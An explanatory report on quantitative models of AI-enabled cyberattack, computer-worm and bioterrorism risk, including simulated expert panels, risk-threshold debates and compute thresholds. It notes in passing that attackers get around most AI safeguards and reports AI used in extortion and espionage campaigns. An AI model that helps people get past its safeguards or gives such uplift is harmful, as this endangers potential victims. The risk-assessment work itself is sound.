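| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 | 19% |
| Chance of success | 3% | 5% | × 1.67 | 53% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 | 10% |
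| Expected yearly damage | $30 million | $79 million | × 2.64 | |

The last column shows each factor's share of the increase, rounded. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI calculates these shares from the logarithms of the changes. The chance of success, for example, accounts for ln 1.67 ÷ ln 2.64, or 53%. A defender could use such a breakdown to decide whether to worry more about new criminals or better attacks.

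The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances that each step works. Experts estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier steps worked, since one failed step ends the attack. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising every step from 50% to 55% brings that to about 5%. Multiplying therefore reveals the combined effect of small improvements that an analyst might dismiss when looking at any one step. It also compounds errors, so experts who overestimate every step by five percentage points would produce the same rise without any real improvement.

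The models' starting figures describe attacks without AI and rely mostly on data from before criminals used AI widely. Even these figures are uncertain, because attackers seldom publish their failures and companies often hide the attacks they suffer. One specialist reviewed each model.

To represent AI's abilities, the team chose two of the 24 cybersecurity benchmarks it looked at. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay outsiders for finding them. The team rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had another AI do the grading. It tied each factor to one benchmark and asked experts about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, it told the experts to assume that the AI could do that task and everything easier. The models give results for the best AI of late 2025,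 which completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a "saturated" level of ability, at which AI can reliably do everything in both.

Linking each factor to both benchmarks would have been more realistic, since most steps draw on more than one skill. But five levels on each benchmark make 25 combinations, so a model with ten factors would need 250 estimates from every expert instead of 50.

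### Where the modellers stopped splitting

Security specialists often draw attack trees, which show the possible routes through a network and resemble the fault trees of the 1975 reactor study. Murray and colleagues decided against them for three reasons. First, a tree describes one network, and AI may help attackers differently on another. Second, there is little data about specific networks. Third, experts might find it impossible to estimate all the probabilities in a tree, let alone the dependencies between them, and having so many parameters would also make it easy to fit the model to noise.

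They worked instead from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data from it. By default they treated each aim as one step, but they dropped an aim if failing at it would not stop the attack or if other steps already included its effect.

The team splits an aim into separate methods only if AI's abilities differ meaningfully between them, and then includes only the essential methods. It doesn't split an aim if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, which is usual for state-backed groups. It also doesn't split aims that attackers nearly always achieve, because AI could do little to raise their success rate.

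A modeler who splits a step into parts must also decide how the parts combine. For example, an attacker might have two methods, with success rates of 30% and 40%. If the attacker needs both to work, the step succeeds 12% of the time. If the attacker can try both and needs only one to work, it succeeds 58% of the time. If the attacker can try only one, the success rate is between 30% and 40%. These differences are far larger than the likely disagreements about the success rates themselves, so splitting a step carelessly can easily give a worse estimate than leaving it whole.

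To reduce the experts' workload, the team didn't ask about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. AI can raise the success rate of such a step by a factor of at most 1.18 (1 ÷ 0.85), while a step that starts at 20% could improve fivefold. Leaving out one step above the 85% cutoff is reasonable, but an estimate that leaves out four could miss almost a doubling of the risk, though only if AI made all four certain to succeed.

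The team acknowledges a drawback of stopping at 14 aims. An attacker may pursue the same aim several times in one attack, and the second time is often easier because the first method still works. The expert has to give one probability that covers all these attempts. This keeps the diagram simple, but nobody can inspect how the expert combined the attempts. The models also treat each step as a plain success or failure, although a clumsy break-in may succeed and still make detection more likely later.

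### One human panel and its stand-ins

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which a capable criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, in two rounds separated by an online discussion led by superforecasters. SaferAI estimates that the work required about $10,000 and eight weeks.

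At that price, human panels for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, far less than the $4 million spent on the reactor study, but qualified people were harder to find than the money.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI in the question became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Some answers also suggest fatigue or confusion. One expert gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability, and another's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it.

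If this pattern holds generally, SaferAI has put most of its detail where the experts disagree least, because it breaks the chance of success into many steps but leaves the number of attackers as a single guess. However, the team's analysis of all nine models found that the four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in total damage, though eight of those models have no human estimates of AI's effect.

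For those eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible figures. In the ransomware scenario, which a human panel also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Two factors that are each 70% too low reduce their product to 9% of its correct value, and the panel's estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

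The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could do a harder task, even though the instructions said it could do the easier ones too.

### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage. This evidence is weakened by the team's choice of scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, who send fraudulent emails to trick people into giving something away. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, and no human panel worked on this scenario, so the estimate relies more on a language model's answers about phishing than on measurements of AI.

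Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI might get in a skilled attacker's way. The team found a second cause in the statistics. For quantities, the models calculate an average from the lowest plausible value a, the best guess m and the highest plausible value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

In an invented example, an estimate without AI has a low of 2, a best guess of 10 and a high of 100, which averages 23.7. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps slightly might answer 8, 12 and 20. The best guess has gone up, but the average has fallen to 12.7 because the high estimate dropped from 100 to 20. The simulated experts often gave narrow ranges like this, which made it look as if AI reduced crime. Readers would need to see the ranges behind the final figures to discover this.

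At the saturated level, risk was higher again, and in almost every scenario the spread of possible totals widened as AI became more capable. The human panel's estimates also became more lopsided, with a growing chance of very large losses. This is reasonable, because the experts had seen what current AI could do but had to imagine what more capable AI could do. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern, which is a serious fault in a model meant for warning about future systems.

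SaferAI included small and large versions of two attacks to see whether AI would let criminals move up to better-defended targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure. None of the four main factors was consistently the most important. The findings about individual attack steps are the most useful for defenders. In the scenario with the human panel, some steps remained major obstacles at every level of AI ability, but the order of others changed. Without AI, gaining higher access rights was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network, but with the best AI of late 2025 the reverse was true. The best place to spend money on defence may therefore change too, which a single estimate of total damage could not have shown.

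Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which defences to look at first. The nine figures also don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted crime, because the team narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate.

The models leave out two things that matter a good deal for decisions about releasing a system. They keep defences fixed while attackers improve. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because criminals can currently get around most safeguards. The team notes that one extra factor could represent the chance of getting access. If safeguards kept useful help from four in five attackers, the $49 million increase in the table above would shrink to about $10 million. For a company comparing safeguards, that factor could be more useful than all the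 attack steps.

### Testing the simulated experts

SaferAI has published the code for its simulated experts and promised to release all nine models in full. When it announced this, it had not yet compared any of the models with records of real attacks. Murray and colleagues point out in an earlier paper that numerical estimates at least make such a comparison possible. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage but yearly losses do not change, the modellers know that the model needs review.

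Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later tested simulated experts more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. They gave panels of five simulated specialists the scores of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score, and asked the panels to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the specialists, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and true scores on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero.

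Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report, so this is not an independent check. Predicting an AI's test score is also a different task from predicting what criminals will do with the AI. The second experiment removed information step by step and showed that most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI was taking the test. A language model's training data may well include a lot about other AI systems, but little reliable information exists about how often criminal groups fail.

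Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise with simulated panels. The panels' estimates followed the human ones for probabilities but diverged for the number of attackers and attempts, as SaferAI had found. This time one of the two AI systems estimated bigger increases than the humans did at high levels of AI ability, so simulated experts are not always more cautious than human ones. The choice of system mattered more than the choice of role. In the first round, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles played by the same system and 4.8 points between systems playing the same role. Five roles played by one system are therefore a poor substitute for five people. That system's mistakes will also tend to affect every step and scenario rather than cancel out.

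The panels' stated ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers suggest treating disagreement between different AI systems as a better sign of uncertainty.

Simulated panels have the clear advantage that an analyst can run them again. The researchers repeated a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then gave the GPT-5.1 panel observations made after the original study. Its central estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the 22 scientists from the original study would have taken months.

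The ease of producing estimates with simulated panels also removes a limit on the size of risk models. When an expert needs weeks to estimate each parameter, modellers have to ask whether they need it. SaferAI's simulated panels supplied thousands of estimates, and a larger model would have taken little more effort. The only remaining reason to limit a model's size is then the accuracy of each estimate, which is poor for quantities. The problem will be worse where there are few records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which considers SaferAI's method for biological weapons, notes that experts there have no database of past attacks to consult and must reason about events that have not happened.

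### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had co-written an earlier framework with several of SaferAI's staff, questioned the whole approach in an online discussion of the models. He suspected that the team would get a better estimate of yearly damage by describing a new AI system to the experts and asking them for that figure directly. He thought this was especially clear when experts know more about a system than its benchmark scores. He still wanted them to explain their reasoning, with small models of their own if they liked, so that others could check it.

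His main reason was that the formula leaves out what he calls crucial considerations, each of which could change the answer enormously. If attacks become more profitable, criminals may launch many more of them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. AI may help defenders find flaws in their own software first, or it may publicise flaws faster than anyone can fix them. An expert who estimates the total directly can take all this into account, if only roughly.

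Jakub Kryś, one of the SaferAI modellers, replied that experts in the workshops had found narrow questions easier and had agreed on them more readily. People misread even narrow questions, and he feared that experts asked for a total would each picture a different scenario without saying so. Nobody would then know whether they disagreed about the facts or about the question. He also said that the team wanted to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is. He admitted that he did not know whether the answers to narrow questions are still better after they are combined.

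Roger thought easy agreement among experts was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow fact but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the facts. By combining them with its own formula, SaferAI would hide "massive uncertainty" in a structure that most of the experts might reject.

Kryś answered that this assumes the experts have the same scenario in mind. He conceded that their different interpretations might be useful, since averaging over them could work like the wisdom of a crowd, but said that SaferAI had not tested this. The team had considered adding links between factors, such as one between profits and the number of attacks, but each link needs another estimate, and a bad estimate could do more harm than good. He thought the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. In the future, he hoped to ask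 both kinds of question and use the totals to check the detailed model.

In his last reply, Roger distinguished three ways to proceed: ask experts about the difficult overall problem, ask them narrower questions and build a model from the answers, or let one capable group, such as METR, make its best judgement without a formal procedure. He doubted that building a model from narrow questions improves much on one group's judgement, because he thinks most of the uncertainty lies in the modelling. Elsewhere he has compared safety decisions during rapid AI progress to decisions in wartime. He suggests that companies' risk reports should contain less analysis of the kind done for nuclear plants and more about how soon events will show whether their assumptions were wrong.

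The experimental evidence does not decisively favour either side. Kryś cited a textbook that lists studies by O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) in support of narrow questions, but added that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment is more relevant because it scored the recombined totals. Its results favour splitting the yearly cost of ransomware into parts, because the total is very large and unfamiliar, but only if experts know the parts better than the whole. SaferAI's experts were very unsure about several of the parts.

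Newer evidence supports Kryś's worry about misreading. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware exercise, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the explanations, reworded the question, and got estimates close to the human ones. If they had asked only for total damage, an error of this size could have gone unnoticed. But the mistake was possible only because the losses had been divided into a payment rate and an amount.

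Some of Roger's crucial considerations fit into SaferAI's formula. Its experts estimate the number of attackers at each level of AI ability, so someone who expects higher profits to attract more criminals can raise that number. But the formula has no place for how defenders react. If AI doubles the chance of success and attackers respond by doubling their attempts, damage quadruples. If instead only defenders respond, and they halve the chance of success, damage does not rise. Two experts could give the same answers to all fifty of SaferAI's questions and still disagree about which of these outcomes to expect.

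Adding a fifty-first question would expose such a disagreement with very little extra work. The team could ask each expert to estimate total damage before showing them the formula, then compare the answer with the product of that expert's other estimates. A large gap would mean that the formula leaves out something the expert considers important, or that the expert had not thought the matter through, and a short conversation could probably establish which. Asking for a total is feasible, since *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports experts' direct estimates of yearly damage.

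The better approach also depends on the decision. Roger's approach suits a company deciding whether to release a system, because that decision depends on the total and on how the rest of the world will react. A security team deciding which part of its network to strengthen would learn little from even an accurate total.

A third kind of detail, the attacker's costs, might address Roger's objection better than more attack steps would. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that used more than 12,000 incidents to examine what each stage of an attack costs the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a stage as a bottleneck if it used at least a tenth of the attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces that cost. Costs directly affect whether an attack is profitable, and therefore how many criminals will try it.

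### A network for setting thresholds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to model more of the system around an attack, with the different aim of setting risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the levels at which AI companies say a system becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Most companies define these thresholds by capability, such as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low or medium skill, while Meta defines them by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. The researchers argue that thresholds should be numerical, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one, and should rest on evidence about attackers and harm as well as on test scores.

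They propose to set such thresholds with Bayesian networks. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but very sparse ones in which each attack step depends only on the previous step and one benchmark. This reduces the number of estimates needed, but SaferAI acknowledges that it also leaves the network able to calculate little besides the chance of a successful attack. With a fuller network, an analyst could enter a report that staff were falling for twice as many fraudulent emails and see how much more likely that made each possible cause, including AI.

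The Berkeley team's phishing example looks at how AI makes messages more convincing, tailors them to their targets, automates the technical side of a campaign and increases its volume. It also covers how AI helps defenders block phishing, which SaferAI's models leave out.

Including all five influences directly would require hundreds of probabilities. If each influence can be low, medium or high, there are 3^5, or 243, combinations. If a campaign's success also has three levels, each combination needs two probabilities (the third follows, because they add up to 100%), which makes 486 numbers for one variable. A sixth influence would raise that to 1,458. Test results and incident reports might supply a few dozen. In their later review of the field, Jackson and colleagues say the obstacles to large networks include the number of probabilities, the computing needed and the difficulty of getting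 well-judged estimates from experts.

Analysts can shrink the tables by adding intermediate variables. They could combine convincing messages and good targeting into "persuasiveness", and automation and volume into "reach". Each of these needs 18 numbers. Success then depends on persuasiveness, reach and defences, which takes 54, for a total of 90 instead of 486. This assumes that the four combined influences affect success only through the two new variables. If spam filters catch mass mailings but miss tailored messages, the assumption fails, and the smaller network will give wrong estimates for the kind of attack that AI makes easier. Adding variables can therefore reduce the number of probabilities needed while requiring stronger assumptions, so neither count is a good guide to how much a network assumes.

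The Berkeley team offers its network as a way to develop thresholds, without proposing one. The network can estimate how likely a given amount of harm is at each level of AI ability, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Once they have, an analyst could leave the tables rough except around that level.

Keeping the diagram up to date may be harder than filling in the tables. The Berkeley researchers describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month, directing the operation himself. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used AI for 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A diagram drawn in the spring with a human attacker at every step would have needed new variables and links by the end of the year. Such revisions could be slow, because a single SaferAI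 panel takes eight weeks.

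## Short estimates for computer worms and bioterrorism

A model with a few factors is much quicker to revise than a network of attack steps. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published two such models. One estimates the risk of AI-assisted computer worms from three factors, and the other estimates the risk of bioterrorism from six. Both start from an imagined test result for an AI system and estimate how much harm would follow.

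### Three factors for worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti consider worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They sort possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, they estimate the chance that a typical member could launch such a worm within a year (capability) and the chance that at least one member would want to (willingness). They multiply the two to get the chance that the class attacks. The third factor in their estimate is the damage an attack would do.

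The combined chance of an attack is 1 minus the product of each class's chance of not attacking. The table uses three classes and invented figures.

| Class | Willing | Capable without AI | Capable with AI | Attack without AI | Attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers | 90% | 2% | 25% | 1.8% | 22.5% |
| Criminal groups | 10% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| States | 5% | 90% | 90% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
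| At least one class | | | | 8.1% | 27.5% |

If an attack costs $20 billion, the expected yearly damage rises from $1.6 billion to $5.5 billion.

Halstead and Righetti deliberately kept the model short. They argue that extra parameters are likely to be correlated, and that they give researchers more choices that can sway the result and are hard for outsiders to check. But the model can underestimate the chance of an attack because it has no separate factor for the number of attackers. Suppose a quarter of individual hackers are capable of an attack and five are willing to attempt one. The formula gives at most a 25% chance of an attack, but if the five hackers' abilities are independent, the chance that at least one of them is capable is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, including this factor might have been better.

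The modelers chose what to vary by looking at past worms. Around 2000, people with modest skills released worms that spread very widely, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers. Email filters and regular software updates then made this much harder. Since 2009, only two data-damaging worms have cost $1 billion or more: WannaCry (roughly $1 billion) and NotPetya (roughly $10 billion), both in 2017. Both appeared soon after a group leaked hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed.

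Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle is developing what they call an elite exploit, a program that takes over widely used software remotely without the victim doing anything. The leak supports this but also raises some doubt, because anyone could download the tools, yet the two costly worms came from North Korea and Russia. Individuals may have lacked something else as well, or may have been too slow, since software companies had already issued fixes.

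### What the survey found

In mid-2025 Halstead and Righetti surveyed 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters. They asked about capability and willingness, and directly about the total risk. Respondents considered 2026 with no further progress in AI, and then with AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. They assumed that anyone could download this more advanced AI and that it had no safeguards. The table shows the median answers about total risk.

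| | Experts, no progress | Experts, with the capability | Superforecasters, no progress | Superforecasters, with the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected yearly damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very costly worm roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The three-factor model gave a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, though it counts only the first major attack.

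The survey's starting figures for yearly damage, $10 billion and $15 billion, look too high, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find them implausible. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which averages less than $1 billion a year since 2009. Much of the excess probably comes from small chances of very large losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the yearly average. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so the proportional increase is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

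The respondents and the two researchers broadly agreed on the size of the risk but differed widely on how willing states are to release worms and how capable criminal groups are. Some of the agreement on the total may therefore come from errors that happen to cancel.

### Why an order of magnitude is enough

Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, which might be right only to the nearest factor of ten. They conclude only that AI companies should test whether their systems can develop elite exploits, and consider safeguards if the systems can.

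This choice needs very little precision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of finding the capability. If it does, the company adds safeguards that cost $10 million a year and prevent a tenth of the extra damage. The test is then worth its cost to society if the extra damage is above $300 million a year. The central estimates of that damage range from about $1 billion to $52 billion, so the test is worth running under all of them.

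An even shorter calculation would have led to the same choice. If yearly damage has averaged about $0.7 billion and AI triples it, the extra damage is $1.4 billion a year. But a company could not have used this calculation to decide what to test for. Halstead and Righetti had to separate capability from willingness and study past attacks before they could single out exploits.

A more precise estimate would not settle whether the risk is acceptable either, because existing thresholds differ by a factor of 100. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. An increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year lies between the two, so officials would gain more from agreeing on a threshold than from halving the uncertainty in the estimate.

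The median forecasts of when AI would reach this level fell between 2029 and 2032, which now looks too late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier Claude model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level system without safeguards would meet their condition. Their damage estimate is still usable because it depends on the capability, not on when AI reaches it.

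### Six factors for bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a similar method for attacks by one to five people who set out to cause an epidemic. He multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without anyone stopping them
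- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

He then supposes that in one trial AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work, and that in another it helps them make satisfactory plans. The table shows his results before any safeguards.

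| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if one occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, as a US government agency does, so 12,000 extra deaths amount to about $100 billion a year.

The last row shows 2,000 and 14,000, although multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 3,750 and 26,250. The row contains medians from a simulation, and when quantities are skewed, the median of their product can differ from the product of their medians. As with Carlsmith's premises, the mean is a better guide to a decision than the median. The 90% range around the 2,000 deaths runs from 146 to 35,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median.

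The estimate depends mainly on laboratory success and willingness to try, and it rises most when both increase. Raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year if nothing else changes. If the share of graduates who would try rises to one in a million instead, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they exceed 100,000.

Righetti assumed that AI would double willingness among everyone except trained specialists, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Without that assumption, his central values would give a four- or fivefold rise in risk instead of a sevenfold one.

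Nobody can run a trial to measure willingness, and Righetti rates the public evidence on it as poor. Laboratory success is easier to study, but good evidence on it is also scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices made plans but did no laboratory work, using either the company's AI system or a rival's. The result was not statistically significant, yet Reflection concluded that neither system gives novices material help.

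Twenty people are too few to show that. Even if none of them succeeded at a task, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, above the 11% in Righetti's scenario. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 11% would take roughly a hundred people with AI and a hundred without. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly warns that Anthropic's published uplift figures come from small samples and lack margins of error, so their apparent rise and later fall may be noise.

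Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read his draft first, so some of the agreement may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. Some individual ranges did not overlap. Righetti also drew on a larger survey for several of the factors, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), whose 46 experts and 22 superforecasters had not seen his figures.

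Righetti concludes that an AI system with these abilities would justify targeted safeguards. This conclusion holds even near the bottom of his ranges. If the AI caused only 1,000 extra deaths a year, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of them would be worth nearly $900 million a year by his valuation. Whether to withhold such a system altogether is harder to decide, because it also depends on the system's benefits to medicine and science, which he does not estimate.

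### Defenders, extremes and new attacks

Neither calculation includes a factor for how defenders respond. AI can help software companies find flaws and write fixes, but it does less to get users to install the fixes. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days or more to install one. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now do so within two weeks to three months. They expect AI to raise the risk of worms during that delay, but consider the longer-term effect unclear because companies can also use AI to check software before releasing it. A single yearly figure cannot show a risk that rises and then perhaps falls. They also left out attacks after the first major worm, because that worm might prompt either better security or imitators.

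Rare extremes are hard to include at any level of detail. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours until a researcher found an off switch after seven hours. If damage had kept rising in proportion to infections at that rate, the cost would have reached about $6 billion after two more hours and $3.9 trillion after 13. Halstead and Righetti rejected the highest figures because defenders would have disconnected their computers and the worm would have run out of computers to infect. For the survey respondents' estimates, they used a simple range of $1 billion to $150 billion, based partly on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's. In this case, the rough range was better than calculating the worm's spread.

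Epidemics raise the same difficulty. Most of the historical distributions Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Both models also cover a narrow set of attacks. The worm model leaves out espionage, physical damage and worms that rewrite their own code after release. The bioterrorism model leaves out states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests treating its result as a lower bound on AI's total biological risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends estimating uplift separately for different kinds of attacker. States may gain relatively little because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more if the attacker is a state. Touzet and colleagues cite both models as useful but not yet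 comprehensive.

### A poorly known baseline

More detail about AI's effect would be of limited help, because nobody knows the present level of harm very well. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates, which run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate is $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes about $200 billion in losses by individuals, $200 billion in losses by businesses and $100 billion in extra defence, and is based on security spending and on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States, scaled up to the world.

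GovAI points out that a 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to reach some companies' thresholds. But across its range, a 20% rise could add between $20 billion and $200 billion. The records are also too incomplete to show such a rise directly, so modellers could not easily check a forecast of it afterwards.

Suppose an analyst knows the percentage by which AI increases damage to within a factor of 2, and the baseline damage is uncertain by a factor of about 3.2 either way. If the two errors are independent, the extra damage is uncertain by a factor of about 3.8. A perfect model of AI's effect would reduce that only to 3.2. Better surveys of victims would therefore improve this estimate more than dividing attacks into finer steps, as SaferAI's models do. In biology, too, experts told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) that gaps in data make it hard to set credible baselines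 or measure uplift.

### Ranking safeguards

A poor baseline estimate matters less when comparing safeguards against the same crime, because it scales the estimated benefit of each one equally. For that comparison, an analyst needs to know which safeguard removes the larger share of the harm, and these short models provide little information about that.

Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to compare the unrestricted release of a dangerous system with two alternatives. In one, the company keeps control of the system and trains it to refuse harmful requests. In the other, selected defenders get unrestricted access for four months before anyone can download the system. The median respondent thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some expected skilled attackers to get around the refusals or steal the system. Others doubted that four months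 would be long enough, or thought the later release would undo most of the benefit.

The switching test fails here because plausible answers could rank either policy first. Repeating the survey with more people would measure the disagreement more accurately but wouldn't explain it. A model for this choice would need to include how quickly attackers can use a new flaw, how quickly companies can fix it, and how long users take to install the fix. It could leave out most of the attackers' other steps. Companies could now measure the delay in installing fixes, but Halstead and Righetti could not find good recent data on it for most widely used software.

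## Single-number measures of capability: training compute and perplexity

Even GovAI's short models needed a survey of experts and a study of past attacks. Lawmakers have mostly preferred simpler rules, which apply once a single number that a company can calculate itself passes a threshold. The usual number is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another, perplexity, which measures how well a system predicts text.

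### Thresholds for training compute

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × W × T operations, where W is the number of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the system) and T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. A system with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

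| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notifying the European Commission, testing the system, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reporting training plans and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
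| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publishing a report on each new system, reporting serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European threshold creates only a presumption that a system poses systemic risk. A company can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a system that falls below the threshold. One way for developers to meet the resulting duties is to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which includes modeling risks.

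Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. Outsiders can roughly check this figure, because a data centre of that size is hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could track companies by their use of chips and energy. Regulators could also use scaling laws, which relate a system's size and compute to its performance, to predict what kind of advance was coming.

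*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on risk with limits on capability. A risk threshold limits what people care about, such as the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably. A capability threshold is easier to test but further removed from the harm. The paper recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds in practice. Training compute is easier to measure than capability but even further removed from harm, so it suits a first filter that picks out systems for closer testing.

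Capability and compute thresholds have both become less reliable since then, because many older benchmarks are now too easy for leading systems and compute has become a worse predictor of capability.

### How the meaning of 10^26 changed

A compute threshold assumes that a given amount of training compute always produces the same capability. But METR's forecasting model assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year. At that pace, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^25 in a year and 4 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

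Companies have also found other ways to improve their systems. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a system learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system so that its answers and actions earn higher scores. California's law counts the compute for both stages, but not the compute a system uses when it answers a question, even though longer calculations often give better answers.

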